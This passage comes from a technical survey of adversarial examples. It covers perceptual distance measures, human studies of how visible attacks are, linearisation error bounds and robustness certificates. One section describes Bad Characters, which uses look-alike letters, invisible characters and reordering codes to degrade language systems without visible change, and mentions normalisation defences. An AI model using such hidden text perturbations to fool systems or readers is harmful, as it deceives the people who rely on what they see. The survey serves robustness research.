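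For sound, thresholds of this kind have a long history, because formats such as MP3 use them to decide what to discard. A loud tone makes people deaf to quieter sounds at nearby frequencies, and for a moment afterwards. A psychoacoustic model takes a recording and calculates how loud an added sound could be at each frequency and moment before anyone heard it. In one short window of sound, each frequency has a strength and a phase, which a computer stores as two numbers. With Gₖ for the gradient with respect to those two numbers, the best change at frequency k is

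$$\Delta_k = -t_k\,\frac{G_k}{\|G_k\|_2}.$$

This is the colour formula with two coordinates per frequency instead of three per pixel. It is exact for the linearised problem only if the windows don't overlap. In practice they do, so changing one window also alters its neighbours.

In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) first search for a perturbation that makes a speech recogniser transcribe a sentence of their choice, while limiting the largest change to the waveform. They then reduce whatever part of the perturbation rises above the masking thresholds, while keeping the false transcript. The attack produced the chosen sentence every time, and they report that a listening study supported calling the changes effectively imperceptible. Masking thresholds assume that the speech is present and played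 at a particular volume, so a listener who filters out the speech or turns up the sound may still hear something.

### A distance that takes neighbouring pixels into account

Thresholds ignore how changes combine. Like norms, they can't tell an evenly brightened patch from the far more conspicuous chequerboard. A quadratic distance can. It has the form

$$\delta^{\top}M\delta \le \varepsilon^2,$$

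where M is a symmetric matrix for which δᵀMδ is positive for every non-zero δ. The diagonal entries set how visible a change to each pixel is, and the others describe pairs of pixels. This is also the natural approximation for small changes, because a smooth squared distance, like the divergence in virtual adversarial training, has no first-order term at the original image.

To solve the linearised problem, let u = M^{1/2}δ. The constraint becomes ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε, the objective becomes (M^{−1/2}g)ᵀu, and the known ℓ2 solution is u = −ε M^{−1/2}g / ‖M^{−1/2}g‖₂. Converting back to δ gives

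$$\delta = -\varepsilon\,\frac{M^{-1}g}{\sqrt{g^{\top}M^{-1}g}}, \qquad \text{drop} = \varepsilon\sqrt{g^{\top}M^{-1}g}.$$

Consider two neighbouring pixels with gradients 3 and −1, and let

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & -4 \\ -4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With this matrix, changing the two pixels by equal amounts in opposite directions gives three times the distance of changing both in the same direction. The formula gives δ ≈ −ε(0.72, 0.46), so the attacker darkens both pixels. Darkening the second pixel raises the margin a little, but brightening it would create a visible contrast with the first and use more of the budget. The linearised margin drops by 1.70ε. A perturbation along −g, scaled to the same perceptual distance, lowers it by only 1.16ε.

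### Attacks that bound LPIPS

Using M in practice requires a way to obtain it, and M is very large. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so M has over 22 billion entries. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) derives M from LPIPS, the similarity measure based on a network's activations, without constructing the full matrix.

Let φ(x) be the long list of normalised activations for image x. Laidlaw and colleagues define the distance between two images as ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂. They leave out the weights that LPIPS's designers fitted to human judgements and don't square the result, so their values aren't on the same scale as the LPIPS scores reported earlier. They then linearise twice. The attack objective becomes J(0) + gᵀδ as before. The activations become φ(x) + Aδ, where A is their Jacobian, so the perceptual distance becomes ‖Aδ‖₂. Since ‖Aδ‖₂²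 = δᵀAᵀAδ, this is the quadratic problem with M = AᵀA, and the solution is

$$\delta = -\varepsilon\,\frac{(A^{\top}A)^{-1}g}{\|A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}g\|_2}.$$

(They omit the minus sign because they maximise a loss.) The inverse exists only if every change to the image alters the activations to first order. If some change had no first-order effect on them, the attacker could enlarge it without limit, and the linearised problem would generally have no finite solution.

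Computing the inverse directly is out of the question, so they solve AᵀAd = g with the *conjugate gradient method*, which only needs to multiply AᵀA by a vector. Each multiplication takes two runs of the LPIPS network:

1. A forward run on a slightly shifted image gives Av, as (φ(x + hv) − φ(x))/h for a small h.
2. A backward run multiplies the result by Aᵀ.

The method stops after five iterations and rescales d to the right length. If it starts from zero, the first iteration returns a multiple of g, which is the ordinary ℓ2 attack, and later iterations adjust it for perception. With only five iterations, the result probably falls between the ℓ2 step and the exact solution.

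Perceptual PGD (PPGD) repeats this step from each new image and pulls the image back whenever its true LPIPS distance from the original exceeds the bound. A second attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), follows the gradient of the loss minus a penalty for exceeding the bound, instead of using the explicit formula. If the result is still too far from the original, LPA makes the penalty ten times larger.

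The table gives the percentage of images that networks classified correctly on ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the bounds so that people found the attacks about equally visible.

| Network trained against | No attack | ℓ∞ attack | Warping | PPGD | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ attacks | 81.7 | 55.7 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
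| ℓ2 attacks | 75.3 | 46.1 | 22.8 | 22.0 | 0.5 |
| LPIPS-bounded attacks | 72.6 | 45.0 | 51.3 | 29.2 | 2.4 |

A network that resists ℓ∞ attacks fairly well can have almost no resistance to other changes that are no easier to see. Training against LPIPS-bounded attacks improves resistance to a wider range of attacks, including warping, which was not used in training. But it lowers accuracy on clean images by 16.5 points, and LPA still fools the network almost every time. LPA also fools the same network much more often than PPGD does, so PPGD's explicit step misses many successful perturbations. The cause could be the two linearisations, the five iterations or the way PPGD returns to the allowed set.

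Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether LPIPS matches what people see by collecting about 14,000 judgements on image pairs. Participants saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and then the other image, and said whether the two were the same. They called only 4.1% of identical pairs different. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths each, the average LPIPS distance correlated with how often people saw a difference (r = 0.94). Because this correlation uses averages over groups of images, it is much weaker evidence that LPIPS can pick out the one image in a group that looks wrong.

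### Warps and generated images

The warping attack in the table, StAdv, moves pixels instead of changing their brightness. Each point in the new image takes its value from a slightly shifted position in the old one. If the displacement at pixel i is vᵢ and the brightness there has slope ∇xᵢ, the pixel changes by about vᵢ·∇xᵢ. With every displacement limited to length ρ, the best linearised attack shifts each pixel along the slope and changes its brightness by

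$$\delta_i = -\rho\,\|\nabla x_i\|_2\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i).$$

This is the threshold formula, with thresholds proportional to the local slope. A warp that displaces each pixel independently is therefore the same as an edge-weighted brightness attack. It would leave ragged edges. Warps look natural only when neighbouring pixels move together, so StAdv also penalises differences between nearby displacements. The approximation fails when the displacement is large compared with the detail in the image, for example when a sharp border moves by a whole pixel.

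Generative models allow larger changes. A diffusion model turns random noise into a realistic picture by removing the noise in stages. Many such models work on a compressed description of the image, its *latent representation*, which a decoder converts into pixels. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that perturb these representations instead of the pixels. The linear formula still applies if the attacker differentiates through the decoder, but a budget on the latent change doesn't bound the change in the picture. The decoder makes the result look like a plausible photograph, but it may not look like the original.

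### What people noticed

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six attacks that do not bound the norm of the pixel changes, using 346 online participants. Three attacks change colours, and the other three use diffusion models. Each participant rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered by a single attack, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). They saw the images one at a time, usually without the original.

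| Attack | Type | Success rate against the network | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| NCF | colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

Fazlija and colleagues counted an attack as imperceptible only if its images scored, on average, within 0.2 points of the real ones. They used an *equivalence test*, which requires evidence that two averages are close. With an ordinary test, an attack could pass just because the study was too small to detect a difference. No attack came close to passing, and the smallest gap was 1.1 points, for AdvPP. AdvPP succeeded on only about 240 of 2,966 photographs, presumably the ones that needed the least alteration. NCF fooled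 the network most often and produced the most obvious alterations. ACA's images only vaguely resembled the originals.

Two features of the study made detection more likely. Participants first read about common ways of altering images and had to identify the altered image in at least five of six practice pairs, so they were more alert than ordinary viewers. The attacks also targeted an adversarially trained network, which probably forced them to make larger changes, so they might look better against an ordinary network. Fazlija and colleagues give the adversarial training as one reason their images look worse than those in the original papers. The other is that those papers may have shown their best examples.

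Dutta and Zhang report nearly the opposite result for an attack on ordinary networks. Their attack changes only a square patch covering 14% of the image, with no limit on how much a pixel can change. The attacker first looks for a region that affects the network's output but has enough texture to hide a change. Each step then multiplies a pixel's red, green and blue values by the same factor, which changes its brightness but not its hue. The changes are larger where the texture is stronger. On ImageNet photographs, the patch made a ResNet-50 network classify the image as "toaster" 99.5% of the time.

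Twenty-eight people with a background in machine learning compared altered photographs with the originals. Each saw ten pairs with the new patch and ten with a patch from an ordinary PGD attack at 16/255. For each pair, they could choose the left image, the right image, "both clean" or "both adversarial". They correctly identified 4.2% of the new patches, or about 12 of 280, and 94.5% of the PGD patches.

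The 4.2% score overstates how hard the patch is to see. Participants could say they saw no difference instead of guessing, as in Xu and colleagues' study of portraits, and a score this low means they mostly chose that option. Some may have noticed a faint difference and dismissed it because the PGD patches in the other pairs were so obvious. Testing the new patches separately would help rule that out.

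### When computed measures disagree

An attack usually does well on the computed score it was designed for. *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (2022) introduces SSAH, which concentrates its changes in an image's fine detail, and compares it with Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack and with PerC-AL, a colour-distance attack. All three fooled the network on 98–99% of images.

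| Attack | Colour distance | Distortion of coarse detail |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 152.5 | 0.67 |
| PerC-AL | **90.6** | 1.59 |
| SSAH | 124.3 | **0.06** |

Lower is better in both columns. PerC-AL has the smallest colour distance but by far the largest distortion of coarse detail, and neither measure is enough to tell which image a person would find more suspicious. A score that an attacker has minimised is poor evidence of invisibility, because the attack may have moved the damage to something that the score doesn't measure.

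In *SCOOTER*, the computed scores sometimes reversed the human ranking. When Fazlija and colleagues combined eight measures, NCF came first, although people found its images the least convincing. One measure, the Fréchet distance, compares the features of a whole collection of altered images with those of the real collection. NCF scored 147 and AdvPP 1,865, where lower is better. Some of this gap may be an artefact, since the Fréchet distance tends to be too high for small collections, and NCF had about 2,700 successful images against AdvPP's 240. But even a better estimate would still compare whole collections, so it can miss a flaw in a single image, such as an oddly coloured lizard.

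Measures that compare each image with its original did little better. TOPIQ agreed best with people of the 15 such measures, but its correlation with their ratings of individual images rarely reached 0.3. This is compatible with the 0.94 that Laidlaw and colleagues found for LPIPS, because they compared averages for attacks of very different strengths. The *SCOOTER* figure concerns images from a single attack, most of which people rated as clearly altered, so there was little variation to predict. A score may therefore rank noise-like attacks well but be useless for certifying a particular image. Asking a model to judge the images also has limits. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, flagged 89–95% of the altered images from four of the attacks but only 29% of AdvPP's.

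The comparison also depends on what researchers hold constant. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, study attacks computed on one network and used against others. At a fixed ε of 16/255, the attacks that succeed more often look worse on most measures. When Dai and colleagues instead adjust ε so that all the attacks succeed equally often, those same attacks look better, because they need a smaller ε.

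Dai and colleagues also add a penalty, λ‖δ‖∞, to discourage pixels from changing by the full ε. In a single linearised step, the best value of the penalised objective for a perturbation of size s is s(λ − ‖g‖₁), so the attacker would either use the whole budget or do nothing. The penalty can produce perturbations of intermediate size only because the attack takes several steps and the gradient changes between them. At ε = 16/255, the penalty improved LPIPS by an average of 17% without lowering the success rate.

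### Text that looks the same

Some character swaps change a language model's input without changing what a reader sees. The model receives numerical character codes, and different codes can produce the same shape on a screen. For example, the Latin letter "a" and the Cyrillic letter "а" look identical in most fonts, whereas swapping "d" for "P" makes a visible change.

In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) study four kinds of hidden change to text: look-alike letters, invisible characters, control codes that reorder text on the screen, and control codes that delete it. One change could noticeably reduce the performance of the language systems they tested, and three were enough to make most of the systems unusable. The attack needs no gradient because it searches by submitting modified texts and observing the outputs.

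In principle, an attacker could combine these changes with the HotFlip estimate by considering only swaps that leave the displayed text unchanged. A perceptual distance would be zero for every allowed swap, so the budget would instead limit the number of changes. Such swaps are imperceptible in the strictest sense, but this depends on the software. A different font may draw the two letters differently, and a search for an altered word may fail to find it.

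Because character codes can differ without a visible difference in the text, a system may also be able to defend against these attacks by replacing look-alike letters with a standard form and removing invisible codes before the model processes the text. Alternatively, it can turn the text into an image and convert it back with character recognition. Images have no equivalent defence, since the network processes the same pixels that people see.

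## How large can the approximation error be?

The closed-form perturbations solve the linearised problem exactly, but the attacker wants to lower J(δ) itself. The two objectives differ by the linearisation error, J(δ) − J(0) − gᵀδ. How large this error can be depends on how quickly the gradient changes with the input.

### The Taylor remainder

Suppose the gradient of J changes by at most K per unit of ℓ2 distance. (If J has second derivatives, K is the largest absolute eigenvalue of its Hessian anywhere in the allowed set.) Adding up the slope along the straight line from 0 to δ gives

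$$J(\delta)-J(0)-g^{\top}\delta=\int_0^1\big(\nabla J(t\delta)-g\big)^{\top}\delta\;dt.$$

After a fraction t of the way, the gradient has changed by at most Kt‖δ‖₂. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the integrand is then at most Kt‖δ‖₂² in absolute value. The integral of t from 0 to 1 is ½, so

$$\big|J(\delta)-J(0)-g^{\top}\delta\big|\;\le\;\tfrac12K\|\delta\|_2^2.$$

Halving the perturbation halves the drop that the linear approximation predicts, but it divides this bound by four.

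Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, a perturbation to an image with n pixel values can have an ℓ2 length of up to ε√n, so the error bound becomes ½Knε². On a 32 × 32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, a budget of 8/255 allows a length of about 1.74 and an error of up to 1.5K. On a 224 × 224 colour image, the length can reach 12.2 and the error 74K. If K and ‖g‖₂ stay the same, the error bound grows in proportion to n, while the predicted drop, ε‖g‖₁, grows no faster than √n because ‖g‖₁ is at most √n‖g‖₂. Whether the approximation actually gets worse on larger images therefore depends on how K changes with n.

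### An example with curvature

The earlier example had a margin of 0.5 and the gradient g = (3, −1, 0.5). Adding a curved term gives

$$J(\delta)=0.5+g^{\top}\delta+2\|\delta\|_2^2.$$

The gradient is now g + 4δ, so K = 4. The linear formula still gives 0.156 as the smallest ℓ2 perturbation. At that distance, the quadratic term keeps the margin positive, at 2 × 0.156² = 0.049, so the attack fails. The attacker needs a perturbation of size 0.175 to reach the boundary.

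If the curved term is −2‖δ‖² instead, the margin falls faster than predicted and the attacker needs only 0.143. J(0), g and K are the same in both cases, so a defender who knows only these three numbers has to assume the worse one. The margin is sure to stay positive as long as J(0) − r‖g‖₂ − ½Kr² does, where r is the ℓ2 size of the perturbation. Solving for r gives the guaranteed radius

$$r=\frac{2J(0)}{\|g\|_2+\sqrt{\|g\|_2^2+2K\,J(0)}}.$$

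With K = 0 this is the linear estimate, J(0)/‖g‖₂, and it shrinks as K grows. The table also gives the ℓ∞ figures, which follow in the same way from J(0) − ε‖g‖₁ − ½Knε².

| | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed safe radius, K = 4 | 0.143 | 0.098 |
| Linear estimate | 0.156 | 0.111 |
| True smallest perturbation, curved term +2‖δ‖² | 0.175 | 0.136 |
| True smallest perturbation, curved term −2‖δ‖² | 0.143 | 0.098 |

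The linear estimate can be too high or too low, and a single gradient isn't enough to tell which. The estimate therefore doesn't certify that smaller perturbations are harmless.

### How much a one-step attack can lose

The remainder bound requires a value for K, which may be unavailable or far too large. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, work with the error itself. Their *local linearity measure* is the largest absolute linearisation error within the budget:

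$$\gamma=\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\big|J(\delta)-J(0)-g^{\top}\delta\big|.$$

Let g be the gradient of the loss at the original input, and let γ be the largest error the linear approximation makes for any perturbation within the budget ‖δ‖p ≤ ε. A perturbation δ within that budget can change the loss by at most |gᵀδ| + γ. Since |gᵀδ| is at most ε‖g‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, the loss can rise by at most ε‖g‖q + γ.

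A similar argument limits how far a one-step attack falls short of the best possible attack. Let δ* be the closed-form solution and δ° the true optimum within the same budget. Then

$$J(\delta^*)\;\le\;J(0)+g^{\top}\delta^*+\gamma\;\le\;J(0)+g^{\top}\delta^{\circ}+\gamma\;\le\;J(\delta^{\circ})+2\gamma.$$

The outer steps use the definition of γ, and the middle step holds because δ* minimises the linear function. The one-step attack therefore misses the optimum by at most 2γ.

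The linear attack can miss the best achievable value of J by almost the full 2γ. Suppose the attack tries to minimise J(δ) = 0.01δ − δ³ over a single coordinate with a budget of 1. The slope at zero is slightly positive, so the linear attack moves to δ = −1, where J is 0.99. The best choice is δ = +1, where J is −0.99. The gap is 1.98, and since γ = 1 here, 2γ is 2.

The loss is usually smaller, because an attack can predict the wrong value and still choose a good perturbation. In the example with +2‖δ‖², an ℓ2 attack of size 0.156 leaves the margin 0.049 higher than predicted, but no other perturbation of that size does better, because the curved term is the same in every direction. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, FGSM predicts a margin of −0.40 but achieves −0.16. The true optimum moves the third coordinate by only 0.125 and achieves −0.171, so FGSM loses only 0.011 even though γ is 0.24.

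Computing γ exactly is a non-convex maximisation problem, so Qin and colleagues estimate it with a 50-step search. The search gives only a lower bound on γ, so a large estimate shows that a network is far from linear, but a small one doesn't prove that it is close to linear.

### From estimate to certificate

A certificate needs a bound that holds everywhere within some distance of the image. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, bound the gradient. They take DeepFool's ratio of score gap to slope and replace the slope at the image with the steepest slope anywhere in a ball of radius R. No perturbation smaller than

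$$\max_{R>0}\;\min\left\{R,\;\min_{k\ne c}\frac{f_c(x)-f_k(x)}{\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le R}\|\nabla f_c(x+\delta)-\nabla f_k(x+\delta)\|_q}\right\}$$

can change the label. The proof adds up the slope along the path, as in the Taylor remainder, and applies Hölder's inequality. A larger ball covers more perturbations but may contain steeper slopes, so the formula picks the best R. For a linear classifier the slope never changes, and the result is the exact distance.

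In the curved example, the slope within distance R is at most 3.20 + 4R, which gives a guaranteed radius of 0.134. The curvature bound gave a larger radius, 0.143, because it accounts for the slope growing gradually from its starting value, whereas this formula uses the steepest slope for the whole distance.

The steepest slope is hard to find. Hein and Andriushchenko derive bounds for kernel classifiers and for networks with one hidden layer, and note that the computation grows rapidly with more layers. Their local bounds on the slope were up to eight times smaller than bounds for the whole input space. They expect a global bound to be poor even for an ideal classifier. Its scores would be nearly flat within each class and change sharply between classes, and these sharp changes would determine the bound everywhere.

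Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, bound the curvature and use it to make the search for the nearest boundary point convex. For a fixed number η, they minimise

$$\tfrac12\|\delta\|_2^2+\eta J(\delta),$$

where J is the gap to one chosen rival class. On the decision boundary J is zero, so the minimum can't exceed half the squared distance to the boundary. Every η therefore gives a valid lower bound, provided the computer finds the true minimum. The squared distance curves upwards by 1 in every direction. If J never curves downwards by more than K, the sum is convex for every η between 0 and 1/K, and an ordinary downhill search finds its minimum. The method then looks for the η that gives the largest bound.

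If the resulting point lies on the boundary, it is provably the closest adversarial example. This happens in the curved example, where the best η is about 0.07, well below the limit of 0.25. The certificate equals the true distance of 0.175, while the simple formula gives 0.143. The certificate is more accurate because it is computed from J at many points, while the simple formula uses only J's value and slope at the image.

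Singla and Feizi derive a bound on K from the network's weights alone. The bound multiplies the norms of successive layers, so any slack compounds from layer to layer. They tested it on handwritten digits, using sigmoid networks with 1,024 units per layer. The table compares the mean certified ℓ2 radius with that from CROWN, a method based on upper and lower bounds on slopes.

| Layers | CROWN, ordinary training | Curvature certificate, ordinary training | Curvature certificate, training with a curvature penalty |
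|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.284 | 0.485 | 0.847 |
| 3 | 0.246 | 0.069 | 1.078 |
| 4 | 0.195 | 0.005 | 1.053 |

The collapse in the middle column comes mostly from the looseness of the curvature bound. CROWN certified a mean radius about 43 times as large for the same four-layer network, so the network was much safer than the curvature bound indicated. Penalising the bound during training fixed this and lowered accuracy on the four-layer network only slightly, from 98.4% to 97.4%. With stronger penalties, the method found the provably closest adversarial example for 44% of digits on a two-layer network and 20% on a four-layer one, compared with 2% and 0.01% without a penalty.

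These networks are small and the digits are easy to classify. Singla and Feizi expect their curvature bound to be loose for very deep networks, so a certificate of this kind for an ordinary large classifier might be valid but cover too small a radius to be useful.

### ReLU networks have kinks instead of curvature

Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, z) for an input z. Each unit is either off, with slope 0, or on, with slope 1. As long as no unit switches, the raw scores are exactly a linear function of the image plus a constant. A ReLU network therefore divides the space of images into flat-sided regions, and the gradient of each score is constant within each region.

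Inside a region the linearisation error is zero. At the border, the gradient jumps. No finite K describes a jump, because the gradient changes by a fixed amount over an arbitrarily short distance. If the path from 0 to δ crosses borders at fractions t₁, t₂, … of the way, and the gradient jumps by Δ₁, Δ₂, …, the integral for the error becomes a sum:

$$J(\delta)-J(0)-g^{\top}\delta=\sum_i(1-t_i)\,\Delta_i^{\top}\delta.$$

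Crossing a kink early in the perturbation adds more error than crossing it late, because the linear approximation then uses the wrong gradient over a longer distance. The margin also has a kink wherever the highest-scoring rival class changes.

Suppose one unit in the example switches on once the first coordinate has fallen by 0.1, and adds 2 × max(0, −δ₁ − 0.1) to the margin. The gradient then changes from (3, −1, 0.5) to (1, −1, 0.5). The linear ℓ2 attack moves 0.156 and leaves a margin of 0.093. Continuing in the same direction, the attacker reaches the decision boundary at a distance of 0.226. The smallest successful perturbation is (−0.133, 0.133, −0.067), with a length of 0.200, so the linear attack gets both the distance and the direction wrong. This perturbation moves the first two coordinates equally far because the margin is equally sensitive to both once the unit is on.

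If the nearest border of the input's linear region is further away than the linear ℓ2 estimate, the estimate is exact. This rarely helps in a large network, because at least one of its many units is likely to be close to switching.

Some error estimates don't account for jumps in the gradient. *Adversarial LassoNet* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the gradient changes gradually, which gives an error proportional to the square of the perturbation's size. The paper justifies this for ReLU and other activation functions on the grounds that they are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that their outputs can't change arbitrarily fast. ReLU's output does meet that condition, but its slope jumps from 0 to 1 when the input crosses zero.

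One way around the problem is to replace ReLU with a smooth approximation. Hein and Andriushchenko use (1/α) ln(1 + e^(αz)), which approaches ReLU as α grows. Its second derivative reaches a maximum of α/4 at z = 0, so a closer approximation has a higher maximum curvature. Singla and Feizi's main method also excludes ReLU, but they certify two-layer ReLU networks using a quadratic lower bound on the margin.

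### Softmax and cross-entropy add curvature of their own

Even when the raw scores are exactly linear, the cross-entropy loss is not, because the *softmax* function first turns the scores into probabilities. As Qin and colleagues' derivation shows, the Hessian of this loss with respect to the raw scores is diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the list of probabilities. If a perturbation changes the raw scores by Δz, the second-order term is

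$$\tfrac12\,\Delta z^{\top}\big(\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}\big)\Delta z=\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}_p(\Delta z),$$

half the variance of the score changes when each class counts in proportion to its probability. It is zero if all scores move together. For two classes it is ½p(1 − p) times the square of the change in the gap between them, so the curvature is greatest when the network is undecided.

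Because a variance can't be negative, the loss with linear raw scores always rises at least as much as its linear approximation predicts. The approximation can be far too low when the network is confident. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by 10 in raw score. The slope of the loss is only 0.000045 because the softmax is *saturated*, meaning the probability is so close to 1 that small changes in score barely affect it. Lowering the lead by 11 changes the label and raises the loss by 1.31, but the linear approximation predicts a rise of 0.0005. The attack is still optimal, as it is with logistic regression.

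Saturation does more harm to estimates of the distance to the boundary. If J is the difference between the two probabilities, it equals 0.9999 in this example and has a slope of 0.00009 with respect to the lead. Dividing J by its slope gives an estimate that the lead has to fall by about 11,000, when it only has to fall by 10. At a lead of 2, where the network is 88% confident, the estimate is 3.6 instead of 2. Computing the margin from raw scores avoids the error in this example. Balda and colleagues' robustness ratio, J(0)/‖g‖q, can therefore differ greatly for the same network depending on whether it is computed from probabilities or raw scores.

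Softmax also links the slope of the loss to its curvature. Qin and colleagues prove that

$$|\delta^{\top}\nabla_xL|\le\sqrt{\frac{2(\gamma+e)}{p_c}},$$

where p_c is the probability of the correct class and e is the absolute error of a quadratic approximation to the loss. If p_c = 0.9, γ = 0.01 and e is negligible, the first-order change in the loss can't exceed 0.15. A network that classifies an image confidently and has a nearly straight loss around it must therefore have a fairly flat loss there too. The bound weakens as p_c falls, because the loss on a badly misclassified image can be steep and nearly straight at once. It also depends on e being small, which the proof doesn't establish.

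### Bounding the error in direction

An estimate of the distance to the boundary can be wrong because the boundary is nearer or further along the gradient than predicted, or because the gradient doesn't point towards the nearest boundary point. An attacker can remove the first error by testing the network at several points along the gradient. *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2023) does this and then bounds the error caused by the gradient's direction.

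Let t be the ℓ2 distance to the true boundary along the gradient at the image, and d the distance to the nearest boundary point. Then t can't be smaller than d, and Brau and colleagues prove that for images close enough to the boundary

$$d\;\le\;t\;\le\;\rho\,d,$$

where ρ can be any number between √2 and 2. A smaller ρ gives a tighter bound but may require the image to be closer to the boundary. Dividing t by ρ then gives a radius within which no perturbation can change the label.

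In the example with +2‖δ‖², t and d are both 0.175 because the gradient points straight at the nearest boundary point. In the ReLU example, t is 0.226 and d is 0.200, so t/d is 1.13. The theorem doesn't cover this second example because the network has kinks.

The proof makes three assumptions about the function f whose sign gives the label:

- f has derivatives of every order.
- f is positive everywhere outside some large ball, so the boundary doesn't extend to infinity.
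- The gradient of f is never zero on the boundary.

Brau and colleagues acknowledge that these three conditions don't hold in general. They argue that one can meet the second by altering f far from the data, and they treat a real network as a rounded version of a smooth function to meet the other two.

The result also requires the image to be close enough to the boundary. For ρ ≈ 1.461, the value that maximises the lower bound on the radius, an image qualifies if its distance from the boundary is below about 0.135 times the smallest gradient norm divided by the largest curvature, both taken over a region around the boundary. A linear classifier has zero curvature, so every image qualifies. In the curved example, the gradient norm on the boundary is 2.5 and the curvature is 4, so the guarantee covers distances of at most 0.084. The image is 0.175 away and doesn't qualify, even though its t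 is exactly right.

For a real network, nobody knows the smallest gradient or the largest curvature. Brau and colleagues therefore estimated the radius from data, as the smallest distance at which the inequality fails for any image in a sample. They also had to estimate the true distance, for which they used the best result of three strong attacks. For ρ ≈ 1.461, this gave radii of 0.59 for handwritten digits, 0.08 for pictures of clothing, 0.13 for CIFAR-10 and 0.58 for traffic signs.

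Within those radii, t/ρ was too large to be a valid lower bound for 0.1–0.5% of images. This failure rate is low for a method that needs one gradient and about 15 other evaluations per class. CLEVER, an earlier estimator that samples gradients around the image, failed on 32–67% of images when limited to 20 evaluations, though its recommended setting uses 512,000. But a certificate can never fail, and the theorem's guarantee covers only a radius that nobody can compute, not the one researchers can estimate.

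### Random networks are almost linear

Mathematicians can say much more about networks with random weights. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}a_i\,\psi(w_i^{\top}x),$$

where ψ is the activation function, each weight vector wᵢ has random normal entries and a length of about 1, and each aᵢ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has n values and length √n, so a typical value is about 1. The sign of f is the label.

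With high probability, the network's output f(x) has size at most about 1, its gradient has length about 1, and its curvature near the input x is at most about 1/√n, ignoring constants and logarithms. A step of constant length along the gradient can therefore change the output's sign. For a step of length 1, the remainder bound limits the error of the linear approximation to ½/√n. With n = 3,072, this step is 1/55 of the input's length, and the error is at most about 0.009, compared with an output of about 1.

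The curvature is small because the units' contributions cancel. In any fixed direction, each unit contributes an amount of order 1/n with a random sign, so the sum divided by √k is also of order 1/n. In the worst direction, the curvature is of order 1/√n. The gradient therefore stays nearly constant until the perturbation's length approaches √n, the length of the input.

For these networks, if K shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as images get larger, the error bound under a fixed ℓ∞ budget grows as √n, no faster than the predicted drop does for an evenly spread gradient.

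For smooth activations, Bubeck and colleagues prove that one gradient step changes the label with high probability for any large width k that is subexponential in n. They prove the same for ReLU when k is somewhat larger than n and not too close to exponential in n. The ReLU proof can't use curvature, so it shows directly that the gradient changes little over moderate distances, even though it changes abruptly over tiny ones.

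A network that is exactly linear only over a negligible distance can still be nearly linear over a much longer one, as a rough calculation shows. In a network with 3,072 inputs and a million hidden units, the nearest kink is typically about a millionth of a unit away. A step of length 1 in a typical direction switches about 5,700 hidden units on or off, or 0.6% of them. Each switch changes the gradient by a vector of length 0.001. Because these changes have random signs, they mostly cancel, and their sum has a length of only about 0.08, compared with 0.7 for the gradient itself.

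Bubeck and colleagues also note that, for ReLU networks of this kind, stepping along Σaᵢwᵢ instead of the gradient would also work. This direction doesn't depend on the input, so the same direction, with the appropriate sign, can change the label of most inputs.

Other work relaxes the assumptions. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that, for two-layer networks with a wider range of activations, a perturbation can change the output's sign even as its size relative to the input shrinks towards zero with network growth. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) studies networks with more layers.

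None of these theorems covers a trained network. The cancellation requires the signs aᵢ to be independent of the weights wᵢ, but training adjusts the two together. Training can also increase the margin relative to the gradient, which moves the boundary further away, so the linear approximation has to hold over a longer distance. Bubeck and colleagues note a known exception, in which networks trained against one-step attacks can resist those attacks and still fail against multi-step ones. They call explaining this theoretically an open challenge.

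## How large is the error in trained networks?

Bounds on the linearisation error are often too loose to be informative for a trained network, so researchers also measure the error directly. The measured error depends on whether they linearise the class scores or the training loss, how far they move from the original image, and whether they move in a random direction or one an attacker would choose.

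### Is linearity the cause?

Researchers first debated a related question, whether linearity is the reason that adversarial examples exist. Szegedy and colleagues had suspected that deep networks are so non-linear that tiny pockets of misclassified images lie close to almost every ordinary image. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Engineers choose nearly linear units such as ReLU because they make networks easier to train.

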